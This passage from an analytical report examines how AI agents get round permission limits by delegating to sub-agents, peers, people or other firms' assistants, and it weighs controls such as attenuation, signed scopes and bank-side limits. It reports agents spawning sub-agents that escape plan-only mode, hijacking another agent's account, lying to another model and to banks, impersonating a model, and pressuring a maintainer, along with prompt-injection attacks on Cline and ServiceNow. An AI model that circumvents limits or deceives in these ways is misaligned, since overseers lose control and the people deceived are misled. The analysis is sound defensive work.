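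B would do better to check whether the manager approved this particular bill. The office assistant's word is weak evidence of that, and a login shows only which system sent the message. Siu and colleagues point out that a full check would have to establish which inputs led an agent to act and where they came from, and that software can only infer this from the workings of a neural network. If B's model judges whether the manager approved the bill, the company is relying on a guardrail in another firm's model. Code could check a signed approval more reliably, but the two firms would first have to agree on what counts as one.

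The remaining option is to place the limit at the resource, which makes premise 1 false. If the bank requires the manager's approval for every payment above $500 from the company's account, the rule applies no matter which agent asks which to pay. The company doesn't have to predict how other agents behave or even know that they exist. Where it is available, this is the strongest of the four responses, although rent and payroll would need approval or an exception. The limit also covers only that account. If the bookkeeping firm paid the repair firm from its own account and charged the company later, the bank could check only the reimbursement.

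### Whether to forbid delegation

Some systems try to prevent the problem by forbidding users to pass on their permissions. Karp (2026), in *Blocking Delegation is an Anti-pattern*, argues that this usually makes a system less secure. Suppose someone is allowed to read and update a database but not to delegate either permission. They want to run a program that they only half trust, and it only needs to read the database. Because they can't give it the read permission alone, they may be tempted to give it their own login, and the program could then change the database in their name.

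Sharing a login also damages the record of who did what. *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft by Bucci, Caballero and colleagues, edited by Karp, compares it to giving a friend your entry code for a night club. The club can't tell which of you came in, and you can't withdraw your friend's access without changing your own code. The draft calls this kind of sharing impersonation. In proper delegation, each person in the chain gets a separate permission that the giver can revoke. If Dave misuses access that came from Alice through Bob and Carol, Alice can hold Bob responsible, Bob can hold Carol responsible, and Carol can hold Dave responsible.

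People who can't share a login can still make requests for somebody else, which also hides the real requester. Karp therefore proposes replacing the ban with a request such as "Please do not delegate". People who have to break the rule would give a reason, and the system would log the exception. He expects most people to comply unless the rule stops them from doing their jobs.

The best reply came from Jonathan Shapiro, a co-author of *Paradigm Regained*. It appears in *Access control use cases* (Karp, 2025), a discussion of an earlier paper in which Karp made the same argument. Shapiro wrote that a login is the last thing most people want to share, because it gives away far more than the one permission at issue. A hardware token can make sharing impractical, since two people can't hold it at once, and an audit of logins could soon expose any sharing that remained. He considered proxies the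 more realistic way round a ban. Karp answered that when he was at HP, sharing a password was a firing offence, yet virtually all managers shared theirs with their assistants to get their work done. That is one person's recollection, but it shows that a severe penalty doesn't always stop people sharing passwords. Karp agreed that stricter measures exist and that some organisations use them.

The designers of an older digital certificate system had the same dispute. *SPKI Certificate Theory* (Ellison, 1999) reports that one camp wanted no control over delegation because users could lend their keys or sign requests for others. The group nevertheless chose a yes-or-no setting for whether a permission could be passed on. Its example was a government department that lets manufacturers declare their encryption software fit for export, but does not let them pass on that power because it wants a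 direct legal agreement with each one. The designers assumed that users would value their keys too much to lend them, or that hardware would prevent copying. They conceded that neither would stop a user from signing on somebody else's behalf.

Both sides were mainly predicting what people do, and AI agents differ from people in ways that affect each argument. An operator can keep a login out of an agent's reach by storing it in the harness or behind a separate boundary, so Karp's warning about shared credentials applies less to a well-isolated agent than to an office worker. His warning about proxies applies more, because an agent that can exchange messages needs no special skill to relay a request. A polite "Please do not delegate" is only a written instruction to a model, and Bucci and colleagues themselves note that agents have circumvented rules to complete their tasks.

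Forbidding the office assistant to delegate its permissions by sharing its credential would not stop the $1,800 payment. The office assistant passes on only a task, and the bookkeeper's assistant pays with its own login. The bank's record shows that the bookkeeping firm made the payment, but not who asked for it. To keep that information, the two firms would have to log the request along with the payment.

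### When asking is legitimate

When a limit stops an agent, it should often ask for help. Suppose a colleague in the accounts department is allowed to pay bills up to $5,000. The office assistant sends her the $1,800 invoice, tells her that its own limit blocked the payment, and asks her to decide. This request is legitimate, but it would not be if the assistant falsely told her that the manager had approved the bill, or if it asked one colleague after another until somebody agreed.

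Whether the colleague's agreement is enough depends on the reason for the limit. If the company set it because models sometimes misread amounts, she deals with that risk by checking the invoice. If the manager wants to approve every large bill personally, her permission isn't enough, and she should ask the manager.

The assistant might instead hand the bill to a sub-agent, a second agent started to do part of its work. Giving a sub-agent 50 invoices to sort is ordinary delegation and needs no new approval. But a sub-agent can't supply the approval the assistant lacks, because it works for the same manager and nobody has given it a separate right to decide. If its payments go through the same $500 check, a request to pay $1,800 fails. If the harness gives it a card with a higher cap, the payment succeeds, and the company should correct the configuration. The company controls both agents, so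 it can do this without anyone else's cooperation.

The bookkeeping firm's assistant has a separate permission, which the company granted for rent and payroll. That permission would also let it pay for the printer repair, but doing so is outside the firm's assigned scope. If it pays merely because the office assistant asked, both agents have gone beyond what anyone authorised. But if the two companies have agreed that the firm will pay larger bills once the manager approves them, forwarding the invoice with her approval is the correct procedure, even though the assistant makes the same $1,800 payment from the same account.

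The office assistant lacks permission to make the payment in all these cases, so the lack of permission can't be what makes a request improper. A request is legitimate if somebody entitled to decide about the bill has already approved it, or if the request gives such a person the relevant facts and asks them to decide. Siu and colleagues similarly argue that any action can be legitimate or a violation depending on whose instruction led to it and what purpose it serves.

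A request that helps with the task can still be unauthorized. In another example from Siu and colleagues, a user asks a cooking assistant to order ingredients, and a recipe page contains an instruction to use a particular payment method. They count this as a violation because only the user may choose the payment method, even though paying serves the user's purpose. Their formal condition on the source of instructions would still allow it, because the condition permits an outside instruction whenever the resulting action serves the task. The same problem could arise if the printer invoice included a request that customers send large bills to their bookkeepers. Paying the bill might be part of the assistant's job, but the repair firm has no right to decide whose permission the company uses.

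## Public cases in which a second system carried out the action

According to Reid and colleagues, an agent that lacks permission for an action can ask an agent that has permission to take it, or launch a new agent that does. For example, the office assistant could forward the $1,800 invoice to the bookkeeper's assistant, or start a new agent whose payment card has a higher cap.

Reid and colleagues think language models are especially likely to do what another agent asks, because developers generally don't train them to question the authority behind a prompt. Launching works only in systems that let agents start other agents, so an operator who doesn't need that feature can prevent launching by removing the feature.

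Public cases include examples of both patterns, as well as some in which an agent tried to act through a person. The cases differ in who could have added the missing check and in whether an attacker was involved. A successful attack proves that a blocked action can be carried out through another system, but only cases in which nobody told the agent to involve the other system show that agents do this on their own.

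### A sub-agent

*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) collects posts on X in which users shared transcripts or screenshots of AI systems misbehaving. In one post, a Gemini coding agent was in a plan-only mode, meant for planning changes rather than making them. It reportedly started another agent that had permission to edit files and used it to make the changes. The account mentions no attacker. The harness should have prevented the new agent from getting more permission than the agent that started it. The case is based on one user's post, and the published summary doesn't establish whether code enforced the plan-only mode or the model had only been instructed to follow it.

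OpenAI has found similar behaviour in its own coding agents, some of which called other versions of themselves to get around restrictions. This is firmer evidence than a screenshot because OpenAI could read those agents' full transcripts.

Agents also start sub-agents without approval when no limit prevents it. In another of the collected posts, an agent named JARVIS created and deployed a second agent to help with a heavy workload, without asking its user. JARVIS already had the access it needed, and no check required approval for new agents. Mittal and colleagues' category "unsanctioned delegation" covers both agents that start too many sub-agents and agents that give sub-agents excessive permissions, so its 0.6% share of user-reported failures includes both problems.

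An agent can also give a false account of what it delegated. One user asked an agent running the Kimi model to start Claude Opus. The agent failed to start Opus, then posed as Opus for seven hours before admitting it. Owners therefore need a record from the harness, rather than the model's account, to know which agents ran.

The Cline incident of early 2026 also put a new agent on people's computers, but this time an attacker caused it. Cline is an AI coding assistant whose makers used another AI agent to sort bug reports submitted by the public. Krebs on Security (2026) relays the security firm grith.ai's account that an attacker planted an instruction in one of those reports. The attacker then exploited further weaknesses to get an unauthorised package into an official Cline update. The update installed the agent OpenClaw, with full access to the machine, on thousands of computers without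 their owners' consent.

Outsiders had no permission to publish Cline updates, so the attacker had to use Cline's own permission. The update then relied on the permission that developers had given Cline on their machines. No check established whether the author of a bug report was entitled to instruct the agent that sorted the reports, and developers were not asked before a new agent was installed.

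Grith.ai compares the incident to a confused deputy. The comparison fits the permissions, but the incident is poor evidence about how agents behave when a limit stops them, because no agent was stopped by a limit and then chose OpenClaw to get around it. The sorting agent accepted a stranger's instruction, and the attacker and the update process carried out the remaining steps. The details are secondhand, since Krebs on Security repeats the security firm's account.

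### A peer in the same organisation

The security firm AppOmni found that an attacker could plant text in ServiceNow's software that led a harmless agent to recruit a more powerful one, The Hacker News reported in November 2025. ServiceNow replied that the system worked as intended. The company later revised its documentation to describe the risks more clearly.

AppOmni agreed that this was not a bug, because the default settings allowed agents to find and call each other. The software worked as designed, but an attacker could still misuse it. By default, the agents act with the permission of the employee who started the session. A check on that permission would pass even if the instruction came from whoever planted the text, and the system did not check whether the employee had asked for the action.

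Irregular's *Emergent cyber behavior when AI agents become offensive threat actors* describes several instances in a test network where one agent persuaded another to take a malicious action. No attacker was involved, and neither agent had received offensive instructions.

An agent can also use a peer's permission without the peer's help, which is closer to borrowing a login than to delegating a task. One post in Shaffer Shane and colleagues' collection described an operator who had revoked an agent's access to Discord, a chat service. The agent reportedly took over another agent's account, which the operator had left within its reach, and went on posting. The evidence is again a single post.

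Reid and colleagues describe a case that involved no limit but shows how readily agents accept each other's claims. In the AI Village, a public experiment, agents from several companies share a chat and a file store. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for it for four days, even though people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. A false claim that a manager had approved a payment could spread the same way if agents accepted it once it appeared in a shared file.

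### A person

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) investigated a much more serious attempt to act through people. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise in which seven models attacked simulated networks. The testers had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. AISI found 19 actions that went beyond the scope of the test, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

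In the worst sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. A human maintainer had to approve the change, so the agent invented several identities and used them to press for approval. The maintainer refused. The agent also sent messages and files to other people to try to make them run harmful code. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm.

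The agent was trying to use the maintainer's permission to approve code, and other people's permission to run programs on their own computers. The project's human review worked. AISI's test environment had no effective check on whom the agent could contact, and nothing monitored the runs in real time for out-of-scope actions. General security monitoring eventually flagged unusual outgoing traffic. AISI admits that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

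There is strong evidence that these events took place. AISI reviewed all the runs, and GitHub, where much of the activity occurred, confirmed that some of it broke the platform's terms. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* that Anthropic would investigate alongside AISI, which also plans an outside review by METR.

The implications for an office assistant are much less clear. No outside attacker directed the agent, and nobody told it to deceive anyone, but its task was a hacking exercise. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the intended scope. That can't be the whole explanation, because agents also went out of scope in some runs where they had the information they needed. AISI can't yet say when the agent understood that its targets were real. Most of the 19 actions were part of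 one agent's sustained effort, so 10 runs out of 122 is not an estimate of how often agents try to deceive people.

Outside testing, the highest-scoring incident in Shaffer Shane and colleagues' collection also involved a maintainer. An AI agent submitted a code change to matplotlib, a widely used charting library, and the maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected it. The agent then published a blog post accusing Shambaugh of gatekeeping and prejudice. Shaffer Shane and colleagues interpret the post as an attempt to get the code accepted. The agent had no permission to add code to the project and put pressure on someone who did. The operator had no check on what the agent could publish. The evidence is better than for the other posts because Shambaugh wrote a public account and the agent's owner released its instructions, which contained no request for such behaviour.

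*How Far Will AI Assistants Go for a Refund They Can't Get?* (2026), by the evaluation company Vals AI, describes a simulation of how far assistants go when an organisation refuses a request. Six assistants tried to recover £350 for a train ticket after the 28-day claim period had ended. They could read the live web, but the researchers intercepted all outgoing messages, and simulated recipients answered them.

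When the assistants could not act directly, they turned to others for help, including government officials, legal clinics and banks that could reverse the card payment. Grok 4.7 sent 187 messages in 15 simulated days, 50 of them to the office of one member of parliament. Claude Fable 5.1 told five organisations about a private family illness and falsely claimed that it explained the late request. Gemini 3.8 Flash invented reasons why the user couldn't complete a bank's identity checks.

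Some of what the assistants did was legitimate, since the user had asked for the money and a customer may take a refused refund to an ombudsman. Making false statements was not legitimate, because they would have led a bank or an official to decide based on false information. No attacker was involved. A person who reviewed each message before it was sent could have caught the false claims. Because the recipients were simulated, the experiment shows what the assistants wrote, but not whether a real bank would have paid.

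### An assistant run by someone else

The invoice example involves an assistant run by another firm. There is no well-documented public case of an agent that, unprompted, got a blocked task done by handing it to someone else's assistant. Several cases come close, but each is missing at least one of these elements.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues report the closest public case of a second system carrying out a blocked action. Claude Code was trying to get a transcript of a YouTube video from Gemini, Google's model, and Gemini refused on safety grounds. Claude Code didn't tell the user about the refusal. Instead, without being instructed to, it gave Gemini a false reason for needing the transcript, and Gemini complied.

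This case resembles the invoice example because one company's agent misled another company's model into doing something it would otherwise have declined. But the refusal came from Gemini's own model-level guardrail rather than from a limit that the user or Anthropic had placed on Claude Code. Claude Code also went back to the system that had refused, whereas the office assistant would turn to one with wider permission. Gemini had no way to verify the reason Claude Code gave. The evidence is a user's post, as in the plan-only case.

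The AISI agent also tried to get other people's AI coding tools to run its code. AISI does not report that this worked, and the agent was carrying out an attack rather than asking for help with an ordinary task.

Anthropic's October disclosure is better evidence for part of the pattern. Its models used outside web services to get around their own page-fetching limits, so a separately operated system did the work, and no attacker was involved. But unlike the bookkeeper's assistant, a web service of this kind does not have to judge whether a request is proper.

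In another case, described by Shaffer Shane and colleagues, a stranger asked an agent that controlled a cryptocurrency treasury for 4 SOL, a small amount. The agent transferred tokens of a different currency worth about $270,000, or 5.2% of the total supply. The requester was a person using manipulation, so the case doesn't show one agent handing a task to another, but it shows that an agent can accept an improper request from outside its organisation. A cap on each transfer from the treasury would have limited the loss, whoever made the request.

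### How strong the record is

The cases differ both in whether the second system did what the agent or attacker wanted and in who can vouch for the account.

| Case | Attacker involved | Did the second system act? | Basis for the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini agent in plan-only mode | No | Reportedly | One user's post |
| Cline and OpenClaw | Yes | The update installed it | A security firm, relayed by a journalist |
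| ServiceNow agents | Yes | It could | Security researchers; the company called the design intended |
| Agents in Irregular's test network | No | Yes | The testers' own report |
| Claude Code and Gemini | No | Reportedly | One user's post |
| AISI agent and the maintainer | No | No, the maintainer refused | The testers' review of all the runs |

The successful cases without an attacker come either from a laboratory or from a single user's post. The attempt on the open-source project is much better documented, but it failed. An owner therefore has good reason to treat a second agent as a possible way around a limit, but no basis for estimating how often an agent will use it.

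Posts can be unreliable evidence. Shaffer Shane and colleagues used one language model to narrow about 3.4 million posts to 183,420, and another to score those from 0 to 9. They kept posts that scored 5 or more and merged duplicates, which left 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 516 scored exactly 5, which allows for partial evidence or some doubt about credibility. On a test set of 52 posts, the scoring model agreed with the human consensus slightly better than two human reviewers agreed with each other. That supports the scoring, but neither a model nor a person can always tell a doctored screenshot from a genuine one.

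The number of incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. Shaffer Shane and colleagues caution that wider use of agents, or more interest in reporting their failures, could explain the rise. The count also includes every kind of covert or disobedient behaviour, so it doesn't show whether agents passed tasks to each other more often.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* relies more on developers' and testers' own records. It lists 44 incidents in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention. Of the 24 that METR took from public sources, 21 come from Anthropic's reports on its models and three from OpenAI. This split probably reflects how much each company publishes, so it can't be used to tell whose agents misbehave most. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or notice.

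No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence in any of the 44 incidents, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught them all. An incident in which a task passes between two firms would be harder to catch, because neither firm could tell from its own log that a payment had got round a limit.

Reid and colleagues point out that public databases record failures only once they become public, and that companies worried about their reputation have little reason to report the rest. The lack of a documented hand-over to another firm's assistant is therefore weak evidence that such hand-overs are rare.

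## Making a limit hold across several systems

When one agent hands a task to another, the $500 rule has to go with it. The standard method is attenuation, which means an agent can pass on all or some of its permissions but can't add to them. After a handover, the receiver's permissions are the intersection of three sets: what the requester may do, what the requester passed on, and what the receiver may do in its own role. For limits on amounts, the lowest of the three applies.

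Suppose the office assistant starts a sub-agent to handle the printer repair. Other departments use the same kind of sub-agent for bigger bills, so its role allows payments up to $2,000. The payment service accepts up to $5,000 from the company.

| | $180 invoice | $1,800 invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Office assistant's limit | $500 | $500 |
| Amount the assistant passes on | $180 | $1,800 |
| Limit of the sub-agent's role | $2,000 | $2,000 |
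| Limit after the handover | $180 | $500 |
| Verdict if the check includes the assistant's limit | Pay | Refuse |
| Verdict if the service can identify only the sub-agent | Pay | Pay |

The sub-agent can pay at most $180 for the smaller invoice, whereas the assistant could have paid up to $500. A misread amount therefore does less damage after the handover.

The limit fails in the bottom row. The payment service receives a credential that identifies only the sub-agent. It checks the $1,800 payment against the role's $2,000 limit and its own $5,000 limit, and it pays. Both checks are correct, but the service never checks the $500 limit because nothing connects the payment to the office assistant. Hardy's compiler likewise overwrote the billing file because the system checked the deputy's permission and not the requester's.

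The check therefore needs a record of who asked for the action, and the software around the agents has to supply it, since a sub-agent could misstate whom it works for. Surapani and colleagues distinguish this delegation record from a record of where information came from. For the printer payment, the delegation record leads back to the manager, and the information record leads back to an e-mail. If an attacker forged that e-mail, the money would go to the wrong account even though the delegation record was correct, so a check needs both records.

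Attenuation also means that the assistant can't pass on an approval larger than its own limit. To approve the $1,800 bill, the manager has to issue a new permission for it, which starts a new chain.

### The Agentic Principal Chain

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, builds these ideas into a design called the Agentic Principal Chain. A principal is a person, agent or service whose permissions the system tracks. When somebody starts a task, software outside the model creates a signed record of its scope. The scope S has four parts: the permitted resources R, the permitted types of action A, the permitted classes of data D, and a set X of actions that must not occur together. At each handover the software combines the scope of the agent that delegates with the scope of the receiver's role:

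S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂).

Permissions can only shrink, and prohibitions can only accumulate. The agents take no part in the calculation.

An action runs only if it passes six checks:

1. Identity: the acting agent has a verified place in the chain.
2. Scope: the action, the resource and the data are all within the agent's scope, the action completes no prohibited combination, and it fits the remaining budget.
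3. Context: the request belongs to this task and this version of the policy, so an agent can't reuse a request from another session.
4. Approval: an action with a high impact score needs a single-use approval for exactly that action. The score is a weighted sum of how irreversible the action is, how much it could affect and how sensitive its data are.
5. Evidence: the log is available to record the action. If the log is down, nothing runs.
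6. Intent: the action fits the task that the person declared at the start.

The budget limits things such as the number of handovers, the number of irreversible effects and the cost of computing. Whatever earlier agents use is subtracted from what later ones can use. For example, if the office assistant has spent $630 of a $1,000 budget, its sub-agent starts with $370.

Muruaga proves from these rules that an agent's largest possible impact never exceeds that of the agent that delegated to it. The proof applies to each such pair in a single chain of delegation. Two sub-agents that each start with $370 can both stay within this bound, yet together they could spend $740 unless every payment counts against one running total. Surapani and colleagues name limits on combined actions as one of the two main gaps in existing mechanisms.

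The prohibited combinations deal with sequences in which each step is harmless by itself. An assistant may have good reasons to read a confidential document and to e-mail outsiders, but doing both could leak the document. If X contains that pair, an agent that has done one can't do the other for the rest of the session. A leak in three steps can get past a list of pairs, so the design can also prohibit ordered sequences of three or more steps.

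According to a second theorem, no series of allowed actions can produce a forbidden outcome if X contains at least one pair that the outcome requires and the software checks actions one at a time. Somebody still has to think of every forbidden outcome and find a pair for it. When Muruaga deleted one pair from X, the success rate of data-stealing attacks on one benchmark rose from 0% to 39.9%.

### What the tests of the chain cover

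Muruaga evaluated the design on 3,154 test instances, but most of them did not involve one agent delegating to another.

| Test | Instances | What ran |
|---|---|---|
| Chains of two to eight handovers | 99 | The project's own scenarios |
| InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench | 1,454 | The checks alone, on preset attacks |
| AgentDojo, task completion | 949 | A live model |
| AgentDojo, inserted attacks | 609 | A live model plus the attacker's tool call |
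| Attacks by an informed adversary | 43 | Variants that Muruaga designed |

The two AgentDojo groups come from the same pool of tasks, so they overlap. All 99 chain scenarios produced the expected result. This is good evidence that the code follows the design, but weak evidence of how it would handle delegation in a real office.

The checks blocked all 544 attempts to steal data in InjecAgent, but 60.4% of the attacks that cause harm with a single action succeeded. In those cases the action was of a permitted type, and the design doesn't examine arguments such as the recipient or the sum. The invoice assistant's $500 limit applies to an argument, so the company would have to add a check like ToolFence's to enforce it.

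Muruaga inserted the attacker's call into each run after the first legitimate step, as if the model had already given in, so the results don't depend on the model's own resistance. Of the 609 attacks, 18 succeeded. In 14 of these, the attack was the same type of action as the user's task, and in the other four, the list of combinations lacked a pair.

The checks are fast. On an otherwise idle laptop, 99% of them finished within 0.24 ms, not counting the model or any network traffic. The larger drawback is that agents complete fewer tasks. Across the 949 AgentDojo cases, the share of users' tasks completed by agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell by 13.9 percentage points when the system refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person gave the approvals. Completion fell most on banking tasks, from 68.8% to 50.0%, or to 58.8% with approvals. On travel tasks,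 it did not fall when approvals were available. A real approver may be slower than a simulated one, or may refuse.

All of these records last for one session. In Muruaga's own tests, an agent that read data in one session and sent it in the next broke no rule. If the office assistant starts a new session every morning, the previous day's actions no longer count toward a prohibited combination. A weekly budget likewise needs a record kept across sessions.

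### DelegateGuard

*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) applies attenuation with a different record. Each grant lists its holder, a purpose, the labels of the data involved, the permitted operations and destinations, and how many more handovers are allowed. A new grant can narrow any of these but cannot add to them, and it must allow fewer handovers than the grant it came from.

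If an agent tries to delegate more authority than it holds, DelegateGuard refuses the handover, whereas the Agentic Principal Chain cuts the new scope down to what the agent holds. If both systems also handled dollar amounts, DelegateGuard would refuse the sub-agent a grant for the $1,800 invoice. The Agentic Principal Chain would give it a $500 limit that it would hit later, which would make the problem harder to diagnose than an early refusal.

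A ban on combining reading confidential data with sending outside mail may prevent an assistant that has opened the salary file from writing to the repair firm for the rest of the session. DelegateGuard instead labels the salary data, so a message that doesn't carry that label can still go out. But the prototype assumes that labels stay attached when a model rewrites or summarises the data, and a real system would need a dependable way to keep them attached.

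DelegateGuard also handles cancellation, because revoking a grant revokes every grant that descends from it. Suppose the manager cancels the printer payment after the office assistant has queued it with a sub-agent. When the sub-agent gets to the job an hour later, the payment fails. A plain allow list would allow the payment, because the repair firm is still an approved supplier.

In one experiment, agents running Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, did office tasks such as summarising a contract while exposed to planted instructions to misuse the data. Without protection, data leaked in 38 of 45 attacked runs (84%). With DelegateGuard, it leaked in 9 (20%), and the agents finished all 45 runs that contained no attack. All nine leaks occurred in code review, where the agent had to post comments that outsiders could read.

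That fall from 84% to 20% is little evidence of what attenuation itself does, because an ordinary allow list of destinations also reached 20% in a separate test with scripted agents. The extra records made a difference in ten constructed cases, where DelegateGuard blocked all ten and the allow list blocked none. In five of these cases an agent acted after a cancellation, and in the other five it sent the wrong data to an approved destination.

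Tran-Truong and colleagues also prove that such systems can miss leaks if they check the sender, purpose, labels, operation and destination of a message but not its content. Two messages that match on the checked properties get the same verdict, even if one is harmless and the other contains a secret. A secret can therefore leave through any approved destination that outsiders can read.

The same reasoning applies to requests. If the office assistant is allowed to write to the bookkeeping firm, a check that ignores the content of messages can't tell a question about last month's accounts from a request to pay $1,800.

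The limit also depends on the first grant. Attenuation keeps each agent within the permission at the top of the chain, but it doesn't check whether that permission was sensible. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added one unnecessary outside destination to the first grant, 30 of 45 attacks succeeded, even though every later handover obeyed the rules. Most of the other mistakes they tried either had no effect or blocked legitimate work, which people notice quickly.

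### What existing protocols lack

A company that buys its agent software off the shelf probably has none of this. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) lists eight requirements for delegation between agents, including narrower permission at every handover, a traceable link back to a person, quick revocation, and decisions made outside the model. Three popular kits for building agents, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, meet none of the eight by default. The researchers ran a test scenario in LangGraph and inspected the code of the other two.

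The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, does better. Its authorisation rules tie each token to one server and support tokens that expire quickly. But they don't narrow permissions when one agent delegates to another, or record which agent acted for which. Nothing in the protocol would apply the office assistant's $500 limit to its sub-agent.

Other standards supply some of the missing parts. OAuth Token Exchange can record a chain of parties acting for one another. Macaroons are tokens that any holder can restrict further but no holder can loosen. Dantuluri and Sundi compared nine such standards and found that none meets all eight requirements. No standard yet describes how to combine them so that each handover produces a token that is narrower, short-lived, usable only by the receiver, and checked outside the model.

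Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product for this purpose, so they have an interest in finding a gap. Muruaga, who has no stake in that product, makes the same criticism of token exchange, which is that recording a chain of delegation doesn't narrow the permission passed along it.

Their prototype limited a compromised sub-agent to an average of 1.5 actions out of 8,100, compared with all 8,100 when agents shared one broad credential. The figure mainly reflects how small the assigned tasks were. A more useful result is that a stolen token still worked if the thief could also present the victim's identity, so binding a token to one agent is only as secure as the method of identifying that agent.

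Dantuluri and Sundi cite a study by Zhou and colleagues, which found that more than 40% of 7,973 public servers using the Model Context Protocol offered tools without any authentication. A server that can't identify its caller can't limit a request to what both it and the caller are permitted to do.

### When the task changes

An agent can stay within its permission and still end up doing a different job. Soto (2026), in *When One Task Becomes Another*, discusses agents that keep a legitimate goal but find workarounds that exceed what the original task authorised. Soto proposes requiring new authorisation from outside the agent whenever the task changes materially, so that the surrounding system, rather than the agent's drive to finish, determines whether the new action is allowed.

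Suppose the card declines the $1,800 payment and the office assistant then proposes writing to the bookkeeping firm. The goal is still to pay the repair firm, but the new step involves another organisation and another permission. Under Soto's proposal, the message would not be sent until someone with the authority to approve it had done so.

"Materially" is hard to define. Code can recognise a new payee, a larger sum, a tool the task hasn't used before or a message to another organisation. But if the assistant writes to the bookkeeping firm every day, code would miss the change when today's message asks for a payment. A company could have a person review every message, but Claude Code users already approve nearly all the requests they receive, and more prompts are unlikely to make them more careful.

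Soto distinguishes these cases from failures to identify a task's scope, and argues that the two need different controls. An assistant that misunderstood the manager from the start may never change its task, and a check triggered by a change would then never run.

### An assistant outside the operator's control

The bookkeeping firm's assistant has no signed scope from the company, no inherited budget and no place in the company's chain. The company can't add a check to another firm's software, so the owner of the resource, in this case the bank, has to enforce the limit.

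The bank can apply different limits to different assistants only if each has its own credential. Many customers have made this impossible by giving an agent their own login. In *Scoop*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios on October 22 that unvetted AI agents were accessing accounts at US banks. According to EconoTimes' *Axios Reports AI Agents Reached U.S. Bank Accounts, Sometimes Beyond Instructions* (2026), customers had generally supplied the login details themselves, and some agents appeared to go beyond their instructions.

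The evidence for that last point is thin. EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately verify the detections Axios described. Whether or not these agents overstepped, an agent with its owner's login has all of its owner's permissions. A bank that can't tell the agent from its owner can't give the agent a lower cap, which helps explain why JPMorgan is restricting services that share credentials.

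With separate logins, the company could ask its bank for rules like these, if the bank offers them:

| Login | Rule |
|---|---|
| Office assistant | Up to $500 per payment |
| Bookkeeping firm | Rent and payroll to listed payees; anything else needs the manager's approval |
| All logins together | Apart from rent and payroll, $1,500 a week, and the manager's approval once payments to one payee pass $500 in 30 days |

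The rule for the bookkeeping firm stops the $1,800 payment regardless of who requested it. The rules that cover all logins together prevent two assistants from overspending by staying within separate budgets, which checks on individual agents would miss. They also require approval for the four $450 payments to the repair firm, from the second one onwards. The drawback is that two ordinary $300 bills from one supplier in a month will also need the manager's attention.

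### Signed payment mandates

A bank rule that requires the manager's approval needs a way to recognise that approval. The Agent Payments Protocol's signed mandates could provide one. Suppose the manager signs a closed mandate for an $1,800 payment to the repair firm. The office assistant can forward it to the bookkeeping firm's assistant, which presents it with the payment. The payment provider checks the signature, the payee and the amount, so it doesn't have to trust either assistant. The mandate carries the manager's decision from one company's systems to another's, which a budget or scope kept in the company's own harness could not do.

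The mandate limits payments only if the provider refuses payments without one. If the provider also accepts the bookkeeping firm's ordinary login for the same payments, the mandate adds a record but does not restrict them.

OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, which launched in November 2026, requires a person to approve every purchase. In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) expects this safeguard to disappear and argues that it should, because an agent that needs approval each time is only a faster checkout button. People would then approve an instruction, or mandate, in advance, and a price limit would no longer be enough. Wagman wants mandates to include priorities and conditions, such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me."

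Code could enforce that condition if sellers reliably marked which fares are refundable. A preference for a hotel near the beach would need a definition of "near", and many preferences have none. Sellers also learn more about the buyer from a more detailed mandate, and a shop that knows the highest price a customer will accept has little reason to charge less. For this reason, Wagman adds that other parties should be able to verify the relevant conditions without seeing the rest of the user's private instructions.

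### Websites that refuse agents

An owner can also refuse agents altogether. Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026) quotes an October 2026 report in The Verge that major websites had blocked people using Meta's Muse, xAI's Grok, OpenAI's Dots and the agent from the startup Instinct. JPMorgan Chase and Charles Schwab confirmed that they keep agents out of customers' accounts for security reasons. Delta Air Lines prevents agents from booking tickets. Yelp admits only agents that pay for its data licensing programme, and Amazon said that Muse's continued access violated its site policies.

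By contrast, Walmart, Gap, Sephora and Best Buy let Muse shop on their sites, and Shopify opened its network of shops to agents.

These decisions protect the site's owner, whose interests may differ from those of the agent's user. Yelp's condition concerns payment for data and does not keep an agent within its instructions. A bank's refusal does restrict what an agent can bring about, provided the bank can recognise agents, but it does not distinguish between actions. If the company's bank turned away all agents, the bookkeeping firm's assistant could not pay the $1,800 bill, but it could not run the payroll either.

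One reason sites block agents, according to *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* (Parvez, 2026), is that their defences can mistake an agent for a scraper, a program that copies a site's content in bulk. *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents (The Verge)* (Neely, 2026) adds that stricter defences could also mean more tests for human visitors to prove they aren't robots. In Neely's summary, Meta replied to the blocks that a business that turns away a personal agent turns away the customer behind it. Meta sells such an agent, but the payroll example supports its point. Separate credentials for agents would let a bank admit the ones it recognises and limit what they can do, which would preserve more legitimate work than a ban.

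### What the resource owner does not know

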